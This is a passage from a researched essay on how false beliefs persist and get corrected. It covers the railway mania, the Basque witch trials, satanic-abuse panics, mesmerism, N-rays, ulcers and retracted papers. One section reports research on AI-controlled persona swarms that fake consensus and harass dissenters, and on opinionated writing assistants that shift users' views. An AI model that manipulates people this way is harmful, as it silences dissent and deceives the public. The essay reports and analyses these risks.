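Investment still rose to a peak of about £44 million in 1847. An index of railway share prices fell from 168 in July 1845 to 61 in October 1849. Odlyzko argues that the leading critics warned about the wrong danger. They thought that building so many lines at once would starve other businesses of money, but did not expect the finished lines to lose customers or disappoint their owners. He finds no clear prediction in *The Times* through early 1847 that most railways would be unprofitable. Morrison wanted to limit profits to 6% or 7% of capital because he expected them to be too high, but a few years later railway companies were earning less than 6%.

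An investor could accept everything these critics said and still buy shares, reasoning that if the nation was building too fast, other people should stop. Supporters of the railways also had a good reply, since Britain had spent far more on the wars against Napoleon. Wilson had calculated that the economy generated about £60 million a year for all new investment, and some readers cited this as proof that railways alone could safely take that much.

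Odlyzko suspects that the warnings even made things worse. In 1845 a rumour that the government was about to stop registering new railway projects gave anyone with a scheme in hand a reason to hurry. The rumour is on record, but the rush is Odlyzko's inference. He also considers the opposite possibility, that without the critics, spending in 1847 might have reached £64 million and the losses would have been larger. Wilson may well have been right in believing that he had "saved several men their fortunes".

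Better arguments were not much more effective. In October 1846 the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a widely read survey with figures showing that the railways as a whole would earn very little. Investors ignored it, and *The Times* misjudged it. By then Parliament had approved thousands of miles of track. Over the next three years, Robert Lucas Nash analysed the accounts of individual companies and identified the problems that later brought them down, but he too had little effect on share prices.

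The threshold model would not have predicted success for the critics, because most shareholders seem to have sincerely believed that they would get rich, so a critic who spoke out had few secret doubters to draw in. The railway investors would have had to change their minds, whereas the Saudi men already held the view that the researchers revealed to them.

The critics were safe enough, and *The Times* gave them an enormous audience, but they lacked a claim that investors could check against their own interests, such as a forecast of passengers and fares on a particular line. Lardner and Nash came closer, but neither they nor the more famous critics had enough standing with believers. Railway supporters accused *The Times* of resenting the advertising money that went to its rivals, and mocked Morrison as a shopkeeper. They had also seen earlier predictions of disaster fail. A critic from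 inside is harder to dismiss, as with Alonso de Salazar, the Spanish inquisitor who came to doubt the evidence against accused witches. Sceptical investors can put their own money behind a forecast, which at least answers the charge that they don't mean it.

### Faked crowds

People judge how safe it is to dissent by how many others seem to be doing it, so anyone who can fake widespread agreement can keep doubters quiet. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes how AI might do this. The paper uses "swarm" to mean a set of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories. The accounts pursue a common goal in different words, adapt to replies, and work across several platforms with little human supervision. Older botnets (networks of automated accounts) tend to post near-copies of the same message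 at suspiciously similar times, whereas a swarm could look like a crowd of strangers who happen to agree.

In the simple version of Kuran's model, fake believers can silence real dissenters. Suppose that 30 of the 100 members of an online forum have openly questioned a false belief. Anyone whose doubt is stronger than 0.7 will then speak. If an operator adds 100 fake believers, the same 30 dissenters make up only 15% of the apparent membership, and people with doubts between 0.7 and 0.85 go quiet. Their silence lowers the share of dissenters further, which causes more people to go quiet.

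An operator could also use fake accounts to try to overturn a true belief. If Centola's 25% threshold held in a forum, the operator would need one fake account for every three real members, or 10 for a forum with 30 real members. Paying staff to run them would be expensive, but AI could do it cheaply. However, the 25% figure comes from a naming game. Members of a real forum have reasons for what they believe, know some of the other members, and may notice that ten newcomers keep raising the same subject.

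Asch's results suggest that a fake consensus would be fragile as long as one real dissenter remained visible, and Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to target dissenters. Thousands of personas could send a journalist or whistleblower abuse that looks spontaneous, and the victim might withdraw from public life before anyone had traced the accounts. A swarm could also accuse a real person of being a bot. Exposing a swarm might still help its operators, because people who know that crowds can be fake may stop trusting real ones.

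So far these harms are mostly forecasts. Schroeder and colleagues call them conditional, and note that growing scepticism towards unverified posts may limit them. They also cite the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which relied on people rather than AI. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), an October study of Africa, reports that the components of swarms are emerging but that nobody has yet proved wide use of fully autonomous ones. It treats groups of fake personas directed by people as a separate, less advanced category. But to someone deciding whether to speak, fake personas look the same whether people or AI direct them.

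Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for accounts that coordinate suspiciously, without ruling on whether their posts are true. Platforms would then not have to judge every dispute. But real people also coordinate. When people start voicing doubts they have long kept quiet, many of them say the same thing within days, and a detector could mistake the correction of an error for an attack.

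### Telling a machine, and telling one another

A doubter can also confide in an AI. In Kuran's terms, reputation no longer affects the decision to speak if nobody else will hear. In *It's only a computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Some believed that a computer was running it, and others believed that a person was. The first group reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, and observers rated them as more willing to do so. The interviews were about personal and emotional matters, so they are only indirect evidence about doubts that could get someone into trouble. People who suspect that a company or government reads their chats may be as guarded with an AI as they are with other people.

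Confiding in a chatbot also doesn't help the other doubters. If all 100 people in Granovetter's hall tell a chatbot that they don't believe the speaker, S is still zero. The conversation might give one of them the confidence to stand up, or relieve the discomfort that would have made them do so. Both effects are conjecture, but in the model the second would make staying silent easier and the error last longer.

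AI can also influence what people say in public by helping them write it. In *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set to favour one side. Those people's posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards. Ordinary assistants may have a weaker slant. But if millions of people accept suggestions that lean the same way, the opinions they publish will be more alike than the ones they started with, and people with doubts will see fewer signs that others share them.

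Other AI tools are designed to show a group what its members think. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a system to read people's written opinions on a political question and draft a statement that the group could endorse. Members criticised the draft, and the system revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and the views within a group often moved closer together after the discussion. The successful statements gave weight to dissenting views as well as the majority's.

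A statement of common ground could still leave out how many people agree, which is what the Saudi men learned about their neighbours before they changed their conduct. It could also omit a lone dissenter whose example would have made others willing to disagree. A tool meant to uncover hidden doubt would do better to report the numbers, including small minorities, and to let people answer anonymously. It would also have to keep out fake participants.

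Such a tool would help only where people privately have doubts. An anonymous poll of railway shareholders in the autumn of 1845 would probably have found that most expected high dividends, and publishing the result would have led people to buy more shares.

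## Courts and inquiries that demanded better proof

Alonso de Salazar Frías, a priest and lawyer, joined the Inquisition's court at Logroño in northern Spain in June 1609. The Inquisition tried baptised Christians for heresy. The court's two senior judges, Alonso Becerra and Juan de Valle, were already holding a group of people who had confessed to witchcraft and whose stories agreed closely. The judges came to believe that thousands of people in Navarre and the Basque provinces belonged to a secret sect that met at night to worship the Devil. By 1614 Salazar had persuaded the Inquisition's governing council that the confessions proved nothing.

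The case began in Zugarramurdi, a village near the French border. In December 1608 a young woman named María de Ximildegui came home from France, where a witch panic was under way, and said she had seen some of her neighbours at a witches' gathering. One of them, María de Jureteguía, swore it was all lies. But Ximildegui described the gathering so vividly that listeners began to believe her and pressed Jureteguía to confess. She fainted, came round and confessed. Within weeks at least ten villagers had done the same in the parish church, and their neighbours made peace with them. According to Henningsen (2020), in *Enciclopedia de la brujería*, the affair would have ended there if nobody had alerted the Inquisition.

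### Why the confessions matched

Becerra and Valle treated the agreement between the confessions as evidence that the gatherings were real. The Suprema, the council in Madrid, was more doubtful, and in March 1609 it sent them fourteen questions, some of which appear in *Los documentos de Alonso de Salazar Frías* (Henningsen, 2020). The council asked whether the witches had heard bells or dogs on the way, whether anyone sleeping in the same room had noticed that they were gone, and whether their flying ointment could have put them to sleep, so that they imagined the rest. The judges put these questions only to the prisoners and were satisfied with the answers.

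The prisoners had a strong motive to tell the judges what they wanted to hear. One night a jailer listened outside the cell that Jureteguía shared with her aunt. The aunt said that she couldn't confess because she wasn't a witch and didn't know any. Jureteguía replied that her aunt would never get out unless she confessed, even if it was a lie, and that she had already done so herself. The jailer reported the conversation, but the court left it out of the record.

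Outside the prison, priests described the witches' rites from the pulpit in great detail, so their listeners knew what a confession should contain. The priest of Lesaca also coached his servant on what to say. She named 66 neighbours and acquaintances, then took it all back when Salazar came to the village in 1611. A boy of sixteen told a visiting Jesuit that children who used to go hungry would now say anything for food and drink. Because the confessions shared so many of the same sources, they were much weaker evidence than their number suggested.

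When the court voted on its first cases in June 1610, Salazar alone objected. None of the confessed witches could say whether they had gone to the gathering in body or in a dream, and people who might be wrong about that might also be wrong about whom they had seen there. He voted to question under torture the prisoners who denied everything. This was their only chance, because a prisoner who held out might escape the stake. Two clergymen later did, but the majority overruled him on the others. In November 1610, before a crowd that Henningsen puts at 30,000, the court sentenced 31 people. The executioners burned six alive, along with the remains of five who had died in prison. The court spared nearly everyone who had confessed.

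The ceremony and a campaign of sermons spread the panic to places that had been quiet. By March 1611 the Inquisition had the names of 1,946 confessed or suspected witches.

### Salazar's tests

The Suprema now sent Salazar out to pardon witches who confessed and to look for proof that the sect existed. He left in May 1611 and returned almost eight months later with more than 11,000 pages of records.

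In *Village Infernos and Witches' Advocates*, the historian Lu Ann Homza (2022) breaks down the 1,802 cases Salazar had dealt with. He absolved 1,384 children, meaning girls under 12 and boys under 14. Of the remaining 418 people, he reconciled 290 with the Church, absolved 41 of a light suspicion of heresy and heard 81 retract earlier confessions. The other six admitted that they had gone back to witchcraft. Some accounts round the 418 to "420 adults", although those who retracted included a nine-year-old. Others wrongly report that most of the 1,802 retracted, when only 81 did.

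The small number of retractions is weak evidence that the others had told the truth. Until the Suprema allowed retractions in late June 1611, Salazar had to turn some people away. He thought many more would have come forward if they had been sure of escaping punishment.

Salazar concentrated on details in stories about the gatherings that other people could have witnessed. Henningsen (2020), in *El síndrome de brujería infantil*, gives several examples. A woman of 80 said the Devil had taken three of her toes when she became a witch, but her household said they had been missing since she was small. A girl of 17 claimed she had been taken from a sermon to a gathering, but the people beside her had seen her in church the whole time. In one town, many children said they had spent Midsummer's Eve at a huge gathering. Two of Salazar's secretaries had been there that night and could testify that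 nothing had happened.

Salazar also ran two planned tests. For the first, he chose 36 confessed witches from nine groups. His team secretly took them, one at a time, to the place where their group said it met, and asked them to point out where the Devil sat, where the cauldron stood and where they ate and danced. In seven of the groups, members contradicted one another. In the other two they agreed, which he attributed to a leak.

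The leak is a convenient explanation, and he may have been wrong about it. But agreement is weaker evidence here than contradiction. People who had never been to a gathering could have agreed beforehand on where to point, while people who had regularly attended the same one should not have contradicted one another in seven places out of nine.

For the second test, doctors and apothecaries examined 22 jars of supposed ointments and powders. Salazar's team also tried the contents on animals and on an old woman. Everything proved harmless. The owners admitted they had made the mixtures to satisfy their persecutors, so pressure had produced physical evidence as well as confessions.

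Much of the testimony was harder to test because the witches described events that nobody else could have seen. In Salazar's records, 102 people said they had left for the gatherings after falling asleep in bed. Most said they met nobody on the way and stayed dry in the rain. One man said he and his mistress saw each other at the gatherings but never spoke there, so she could not confirm anything. Salazar reported finding no evidence of a single act of witchcraft. He thought the word of accomplices did not justify even one arrest without outside facts to support it.

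### The rules of 1614

Becerra and Valle, who said that the Devil had blinded Salazar, replied that witchcraft was so secret that a court had to accept weaker proof. Salazar answered that the evidence was doubtful even by that standard, since he had checked supposedly common knowledge and found that nobody knew it. He also objected that his colleagues had sorted the confessed witches into good, bad and indifferent witnesses without any rule, and that another judge might have sorted them the other way round.

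In October 1613 he criticised the court's records, including those he had helped to make. The judges had written down only the final answer on each point, leaving out arguments and contradictions. They had omitted some retractions, hoping the prisoners would take them back, and had never recorded their own promises to free people who confessed. A reader of the record would not have known how unreliable some witnesses were. One man had said he saw the three inquisitors themselves at a gathering with three women, but later decided that they were only figures that looked like inquisitors.

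On 29 August 1614 the Suprema sent Logroño new instructions in 32 articles, which repeated much of Salazar's last memorandum almost word for word. Judges now had to record statements in full, including any contradictions, and note whether anybody had used force. They had to accept retractions and look for evidence from outside the supposed sect. They could no longer convict anyone on the word of accomplices alone, and nobody was to discuss witchcraft in public. The Suprema also lifted the sentences of 1610, for the dead as well as the living.

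Some of these rules were nearly ninety years old. In 1526 the Inquisition had forbidden arrests based only on the accusations of other witches, and had told its judges to ask whether a suspect had been at home on the night in question. Salazar found those instructions in the court's own files. The court had burned people anyway, so the rules alone were not enough. In 1614 the Suprema also had detailed evidence from one of its own judges that the other two were wrong, and it was willing to overrule them.

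It had also shown some openness to criticism earlier. While Salazar was travelling, Becerra and Valle asked permission to jail a local priest who had criticised the witch-hunt. The Inquisitor General told them to listen to such people "con afabilidad y gratitud" (with friendliness and gratitude).

Homza gives Salazar less of the credit than Henningsen does. In Pamplona archives that Henningsen had not searched, she found that some accused villagers had taken their accusers to the royal and bishop's courts and won. Staff from the three court systems had worked together to put things right. Homza also found that the Logroño notaries, who took down the testimony, had been breaking the rules while the judges, including Salazar, declined to control them. The Suprema knew about this and it contributed to the decision, so Salazar's experiments are only part of the explanation.

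The panic in the villages had faded before the Suprema issued the rules. In June 1613 an official in Lesaca reported that everything was quiet and people could sleep again. Henningsen thinks it faded because the accusations had spread too far. In some villages people had denounced more than half the inhabitants, and parents and children were accusing one another, until many preferred to treat the children's stories as dreams. But the Inquisition still listed about 5,000 suspects, and the rules kept the panic from continuing in court.

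Salazar put most faith in silence about witchcraft. He had noticed that no village had witches until somebody spoke or wrote about them, and Valle's visit to the border in 1609 supports this. In five small towns there, nobody responded to the Inquisition's call for confessions until the priests began to preach. Usunáriz (2011), in *Akelarre*, credits the decision to keep silent with sparing Spain the great witch-burnings of northern Europe, although the Inquisition had rarely burned witches since 1526.

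Silence stopped the sermons that frightened people, but it also kept those who had come to doubt the stories from saying so openly, and hidden doubt helps keep errors alive. Salazar's reports lay in the Inquisition's archive until the American historian Henry Charles Lea drew on them in the early 1900s, so for three centuries hardly anyone outside the Inquisition could read the best evidence against the belief.

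The Suprema changed how its own courts acted but did little to correct belief in witchcraft. Salazar never denied that witchcraft was possible in principle. Courts outside the Inquisition's control hanged more than 300 supposed witches in Catalonia between 1616 and 1619, and the town of Pancorbo burned five people in 1621. The Inquisition itself tried a woman in Barcelona for a pact with the Devil as late as 1791, though by then such defendants could expect light sentences.

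Many victims received little redress. The Inquisition pardoned Inesa Gaxen of Hondarribia, but the town rejected the decision and banished her. Salazar wanted the Suprema to prosecute the priest of Vera and two other local agents for abusing their office, but it ignored him. When villagers won in court, their attackers fiercely resisted the penalties. In the village of Olague, three poor suspects shouted insults back at neighbours who had assaulted them, and the resulting court case ruined the suspects.

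### Strong courts and the wider decline

On the French side of the border in 1609, the judge Pierre de Lancre had authority to torture suspects and pass summary death sentences. Salazar believed that de Lancre's commission had burned more than 80 people, although de Lancre's book clearly confirms only eleven. France held more than 2,000 witch trials between 1550 and 1700. *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France* (Johnson and Koyama, 2014) uses these trials to test whether stronger states tried fewer witches.

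Johnson and Koyama start from the difficulty of proving witchcraft under ordinary law. The French jurist Jean Bodin, who wanted more prosecutions, complained that regular procedure would punish not even one witch in a million. A judge who wanted convictions had to bend the rules on torture and evidence, and frightened neighbours pressed local judges to do so. Kings who wanted to collect more tax needed courts that applied the same rules everywhere. Johnson and Koyama argue that as kings made local judges follow those rules, it became harder to try witches.

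Johnson and Koyama tested this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes instead of levels. For example, two regions might each hold 20 trials in a decade. In the next decade, taxes rise sharply in the first region and it holds 5 trials, while taxes hardly change in the second and it holds 15. Something that affected the whole country may explain why the second region had 5 fewer trials. The first region had 15 fewer, and the extra 10 coincide with its higher taxes. Permanent differences between the regions, such as mountains or language, cancel out. They also used data on city growth to account for changes in prosperity. In their preferred estimate, when tax per head rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread around the average), the number of witch trials fell by half.

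This is an association, as Johnson and Koyama acknowledge, because kings raised taxes largely to pay for foreign wars, not at random. A region that came under firmer royal control might also have acquired better-trained judges or more sceptical officials, and either could have reduced trials regardless of taxes. Regions also influenced one another. They cite the historian Brian Levack, who points out that news of one witch-hunt could start another. A lightly taxed region might therefore have held fewer trials because its neighbour had stopped, and the estimated effect of taxes would then be too low.

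Levack's view is close to Johnson and Koyama's, since he thinks that most hunts began with local pressure and that central governments usually restrained them. Other historians put more weight on bad weather and failed harvests, or on the split between Catholics and Protestants, which made it easier to justify executing religious deviants. Johnson and Koyama reply that many places had the same bad weather but tried few witches. Each account could be partly right, because weather and religious conflict mainly help explain why people wanted trials, while the strength of the state helps explain whether judges gave in.

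The Basque case fits the argument about courts best. Between 1610 and 1614 the Suprema changed what proof it would accept, while neither the climate nor the religion of Navarre changed enough to explain its reversal. However, strong central courts alone do not easily explain the case, because the judges at Logroño worked for one of the most centralised institutions in Spain and they burned people too.

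### The ritual-abuse panic of the 1980s

In *El síndrome de brujería infantil*, which first appeared in English in 1996, Henningsen compares the Basque trials with a modern panic about satanic child abuse. Sexual abuse of children was real then, as it is now, but people falsely believed that organised satanic groups were abusing children in rituals that included human sacrifice and cannibalism.

The satanic abuse scare started with *Michelle Remembers* (1980), a book by a Canadian woman and her therapist about a satanic sect she had begun to remember in therapy. The first case to attract wide attention came in 1984, when staff at the McMartin preschool in California were accused of hundreds of satanic acts. The first witness was a two-and-a-half-year-old boy, whose story turned out to be a fantasy of his mentally ill mother. The case ended in 1990 without a conviction. By then similar cases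 had appeared in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany, and Scandinavia followed.

As at Logroño, investigators were impressed that the stories matched. *Patients reporting ritual abuse in childhood* (1991) described 37 adult patients from separate clinics and places who reported similar abuses, and presented their symptoms as a syndrome. The Swedish writer Maggi Wikström asked why children in different parts of the world would independently describe ritual abuse. Henningsen answers that the accounts were not independent, because television spread the stories everywhere and specialists learned from the media what to look for. In one American case, a father and daughter between them produced an account of robed figures stabbing babies. According to *Salem's Lot* in the London Review of Books, the whole family had watched a documentary on devil worship a month before the father's arrest. They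 therefore already had a story to draw on, though this does not prove where theirs came from.

The questioning was similar too. Interviewers told children who denied the abuse that they were bad friends for not helping the others to "remember". Videos show interviewers guiding children towards the "right" answer through tone of voice and body language, apparently without knowing it. Material the interviewers thought irrelevant was later removed from some records. Henningsen set local differences aside when he listed the parallels, so his list probably makes the two panics look more alike than they were. He does note one large difference. In the United States the accusers were mostly middle-class parents running moral campaigns, while in Europe public agencies usually brought the cases, often against people on the margins of society.

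Two inquiries then looked for outside evidence, as Salazar had. In the United States, Kenneth Lanning of the FBI reported in 1992 on hundreds of cases from the previous ten years. In England and Wales, the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine studied 84 cases from 1988 to 1991 and published her findings in 1994. Neither found evidence that the alleged rituals had taken place in any of these cases.

These reports came twelve and fourteen years after *Michelle Remembers*, whereas the rules of 1614 came less than six years after Ximildegui's first accusations. The Suprema could also lift a whole group of sentences at once, but a report like Lanning's frees nobody, and each convicted person must appeal separately. Henningsen writes that American and British courts convicted many people, that families broke up, and that many fathers hanged themselves in prison because nobody believed they were innocent.

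Some courts changed their standards of proof. In Germany, investigators used faulty methods to examine the suspicions behind a group of abuse trials at Worms between 1994 and 1997. The scandal led the Federal Supreme Court to review how psychologists judge the credibility of witnesses in sexual-offence cases. The court rejected lie detectors and accepted a method that assesses the content of the witness's statement, though that method still has critics.

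### Testing an AI summary by the rules of 1614

The tidied records at Logroño were misleading mostly because of what they left out. Anyone who condenses evidence can make the same mistake, and AI search summaries and chatbots now condense evidence for a large part of the public. Four of the rules of 1614 can be restated as questions about how these tools do it.

| Rule of 1614 | What had gone wrong before | Question for an AI summary |
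|---|---|---|
| Record contradictions | Judges kept only the final answer on each point | Does it say where the sources disagree, or where one of them changed its account? |
| Accept and record retractions | Judges left some out | Does it say which claims somebody has withdrawn or corrected? |
| Note any pressure on witnesses | Judges hid their promises of release | Does it say how people obtained the evidence, and who had a reason to slant it? |
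| Look for outside evidence | Accomplices vouched for one another | Does it separate people who saw something from people who repeated it? |

A chatbot asked about the Basque witches would be wrong to answer that hundreds of people independently described the same gatherings. Removing "independently" would make the answer accurate but almost as misleading, because it would still omit the sermons, the promises of release and the 81 retractions. A short answer can't include every retraction, but it can mention that some of the witnesses took their stories back and explained why they had lied.

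Sceptical readers can also accept errors that support their view. Readers who already think the trials were absurd have little reason to check the claim that most of the 1,802 people retracted, because it makes the case against the witch-hunters look even stronger.

A link to a source shows only part of where a claim comes from. A chatbot might cite Henningsen's article for Wikström's remark about children in different parts of the world. The remark is in the article, but Henningsen quotes it to reject it. If the chatbot cited the same article for La Fontaine's findings, it would be right about them, but the user would be relying on Henningsen's reading of La Fontaine's report without knowing it.

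Salazar's surviving papers would be a good test of AI summaries. One volume contains the original confessions of 80 people, their later retractions and their reasons for lying. A researcher could ask an AI model for several summaries of the volume, then count how many mention the retractions, report the threats and attribute each statement to the right person. Varying the length of the summaries would show which of these the model drops first.

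There is indirect evidence that a general warning would not be enough, since the AI agents that Gong and colleagues tested did better when they learned exactly where a message had gone wrong. People reading a summary may behave differently, but if they behave the same way, "these claims are disputed" will help them less than "this witness withdrew her confession and said that her employer had rehearsed her".

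The order of silence is the hardest rule to apply to AI systems. An AI system that never raised a rumour unprompted might slow its spread, as the end of the sermons seems to have done in Navarre, though this is conjecture. But a parent who asks a chatbot whether satanists are abusing children at the local nursery has already heard the rumour, and won't learn what Lanning and La Fontaine found if the chatbot refuses to discuss it.

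## Experiments, replication and the supply of new evidence

Salazar tested the witches' stories mainly by asking what other people had seen. A claim about a physical force allows a more direct test, because an experimenter can apply or withhold the force without telling the person who is supposed to feel it. In 1784 a French royal commission tested animal magnetism this way, which the doctor Franz Mesmer described as an invisible fluid that could cure every disease.

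### Blind tests of mesmerism

The commission studied the patients of Deslon, a Paris doctor who had taken up Mesmer's methods. The patients sat around a large oak tub, holding iron rods against wherever they hurt and gripping one another's thumbs, while somebody played the piano. Some had convulsions, which could last more than three hours. The commissioners, among them Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, sat at a private tub at least once a week for more than three months, and none of them had a convulsion.

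Deslon wanted the commissioners to judge the treatment by its cures. They refused because sick people often recover without treatment. Instead, they made some patients falsely believe that Deslon was magnetising them, and magnetised others without their knowledge (Lavoisier's summary, translated in Donaldson, 2014, *Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism*).

At Franklin's house in Passy, the commissioners blindfolded one of Deslon's most responsive patients and pretended that he had come in. Within three minutes she was shuddering and in pain. In the orchard, Deslon magnetised one tree, and they led a blindfolded boy of about twelve to several others. He lost consciousness at the fourth, far from the magnetised one. They also handed a woman a series of porcelain cups, only one of which Deslon had magnetised. She had a fit at the fourth, which was an ordinary cup, and then drank calmly from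 the magnetised one.

For the reverse test, they replaced a door with a paper screen, and a doctor behind it magnetised a linen worker for half an hour. She chatted cheerfully and said she felt well. At Passy, the same woman had gone into convulsions after three minutes because she wrongly believed someone was magnetising her.

Mesmer's theory ruled out these results, so even a few trials were strong evidence against it. The fluid was supposed to pass through doors and act directly on the nerves, so it should have affected the linen worker and not the boy. The commissioners concluded that the fluid did not exist. They accepted that the convulsions were real, but attributed them to touch, imagination and imitation, and warned that they could do harm.

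Mesmer had proposed a different kind of test in 1780. He wanted to divide 24 patients into two groups by drawing lots, treat one group himself and leave the other to ordinary doctors. The Paris Faculty of Medicine rejected the idea out of hand. Because natural recoveries would have occurred in both groups, a large enough trial could have shown whether the treatment helped. But 12 patients per group was too few for almost any disease. The patients would also have known who was treating them, so even a clear success would not have shown whether the fluid or the imagination caused it.

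The government received the commissioners' report on 11 August 1784, five months after the king appointed the first of them, according to the Project Gutenberg edition of the *Report of Dr. Benjamin Franklin, and other commissioners*. Mesmer's followers were harder to convince. They could object that the commission had tested Deslon and not Mesmer, though the commissioners had foreseen and rejected that excuse in their report. *An Introduction to the Study of Animal Magnetism*, a mocking nineteenth-century review, describes mesmerist societies forming everywhere despite the verdict. In 1831 a committee of the French Royal Academy of Medicine reported on further magnetic experiments. A Philadelphia edition of Franklin's report, reviewed in *Animal Magnetism* (1837), included an abstract of the committee's findings.

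### N-rays

In the spring of 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. They supposedly made a small spark or a phosphorescent screen glow very slightly brighter. Hundreds of papers followed, 26 of them by Blondlot, according to APS's *September 1904*. Researchers, most of them French, reported N-rays coming from the sun, metals and the human brain.

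Many other physicists saw nothing. Their failures did not settle the dispute, because believers replied that the doubters' eyes were not sensitive enough. Robert Wood, an American physicist who had also failed to detect the rays, went to France in the summer of 1904 and tested whether the believers could see them.

Wood's letter to *Nature*, which Kook Science's *N-ray* reprints, describes several such tests. He asked his hosts to say, by watching the screen, when he put his hand in the path of the rays, and they never got it right. In the dark, he removed the aluminium prism that supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum, and they went on finding the spectrum in the same places. He asked them three times whether the prism's edge pointed left or right, and they were wrong every time, which they blamed on fatigue. Finally, he secretly replaced a steel file that was supposed to give off the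 rays with a piece of wood, and his colleague still saw the effect.

Some of these results are weak on their own. Someone guessing left or right has a one in eight chance of being wrong three times in a row, and Wood was the only witness to his own tricks. But the believers failed every test he set, and their failures explained why so many careful physicists had seen nothing. Wood also proposed a test that did not depend on trusting him. One person would put either a wet or a dry paper screen in front of the rays, and another, who didn't know which, would take a dozen photographs. Water was supposed to block N-rays, so the photographs should differ if the rays were real.

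*Nature* published Wood's letter on 29 September 1904, about a year and a half after Blondlot's announcement. Within months almost nobody believed in N-rays, though Blondlot kept working on them for years. The people who had to be convinced were physicists, and most had probably tried the experiment or knew someone who had. Wood's letter explained something they had already noticed.

### Stomach ulcers

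Doctors took much longer to accept that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach tissue. At the time, most doctors blamed ulcers on excess acid, often brought on by stress. Warren and a colleague, Barry Marshall, examined 100 patients and reported in *The Lancet* in 1984 that nearly all those with ulcers carried the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*.

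That left open whether the bacteria caused ulcers or just thrived in damaged stomachs. Marshall drank a culture of them and developed an inflamed stomach, but not an ulcer. In 1988, Marshall, Warren and colleagues published better evidence from a trial that randomly assigned 100 ulcer patients to different drugs. Within a year, 84% of healed ulcers came back in patients who still had the bacteria, compared with only 21% in patients whose treatment had cleared them.

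In 1994, ten years after the *Lancet* paper and fifteen after Warren's first observation, a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. Many doctors still took several more years to change their prescriptions. In *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?* (2004), the physician Kimball Atwood argues that the story of a stubborn profession is largely a myth, because researchers took the idea seriously early on and needed time to test it. The dates mostly support this for the years up to 1988, but his argument explains less well why practice took so long to change afterwards.

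One likely reason is that thousands of doctors had to be convinced, and few could check the claim for themselves. A physicist could look for N-rays in an afternoon, but a doctor had to treat patients and wait a year to see whose ulcers returned. Acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers for a while, so doctors' own experience seemed to confirm the old theory. No government was enforcing the error, though, as the Soviet Union did with Trofim Lysenko's false genetics.

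### Do opponents have to die?

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened to areas of the life sciences after 452 eminent researchers died while still active, comparing them with similar areas whose eminent researchers were still alive.

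After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published about 20% fewer papers in the star's area. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leader who is still alive.

This supports part of Planck's remark. Eminent people can keep new ideas out of a field, even without meaning to. But the study measured who published and how often others cited them, not whether the dead scientists had been wrong. The ulcer and N-ray cases fit the remark badly. Physicists gave up N-rays while Blondlot was alive and still defending them, and most of the ulcer specialists who changed their minds in the early 1990s had already been practising in 1984.

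### Retracted papers that stay in use

When a journal finds that a paper is seriously wrong or fraudulent, it can retract it. This publicly withdraws the paper, though the text usually stays online with a notice. Many later authors miss the notice. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited an article after its retraction. Only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction.

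Some of these citations are harmless, because an author may cite a retracted paper for a method or background that is still sound. But readers who don't know about the retraction can't tell which citations are harmless. Authors may also copy references from one another without checking the original, much as people in a cascade copy choices without seeing the evidence.

AI systems could check for retractions every time they cite a paper, but tests from 2025 suggest that they often failed to. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to assess 217 prominent papers 30 times each. All the papers had been retracted or were otherwise in doubt. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors, and the model gave 190 of the papers fairly high marks. When asked about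 61 claims from such papers, it endorsed them about two-thirds of the time.

The model had no access to the web. Newer systems that search before answering can find a retraction notice, but they can also retrieve a copy of the paper without the notice, or a review article that cited the paper before it was retracted. Human authors make similar mistakes when they cite retracted papers, but a chatbot can repeat the discredited claim to far more people than one careless citation reaches.

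### AI as a checker of papers

In 2024 a study of toxic flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils frightened many people into throwing theirs away. The study multiplied 7,000 by 60 and got 42,000 instead of 420,000, which made the estimated exposure look close to the safety limit when it was less than a tenth of that limit. The mistake inspired volunteers to start the Black Spatula Project, which uses AI to look for errors in papers.

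Gibney (2025) reports in *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* that the project had checked about 500 papers, with false alarms in roughly 10% of cases. A rival system, YesNoError, had processed more than 37,000. A researcher who looked at 40 of the papers it flagged found 14 false alarms.

AI checkers' success rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son and colleagues (2025) collected 83 papers containing 91 known errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best system they tested, found 21.1% of these errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it flagged, about one in sixteen, matched a known error, although some of the others may have been real mistakes that nobody had reported. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had experts review 316 possible errors that a checker built on the newer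 GPT-5 had found in AI research papers. The experts confirmed 263 (83%), most of them minor.

The two studies are hard to compare, because one looked for known serious errors and the other counted any mistake that experts would confirm. Together, they suggest that AI checkers were becoming useful for finding slips, such as a wrong formula or a number that didn't match its table. They give less reason to conclude that a paper is sound when a checker finds nothing.

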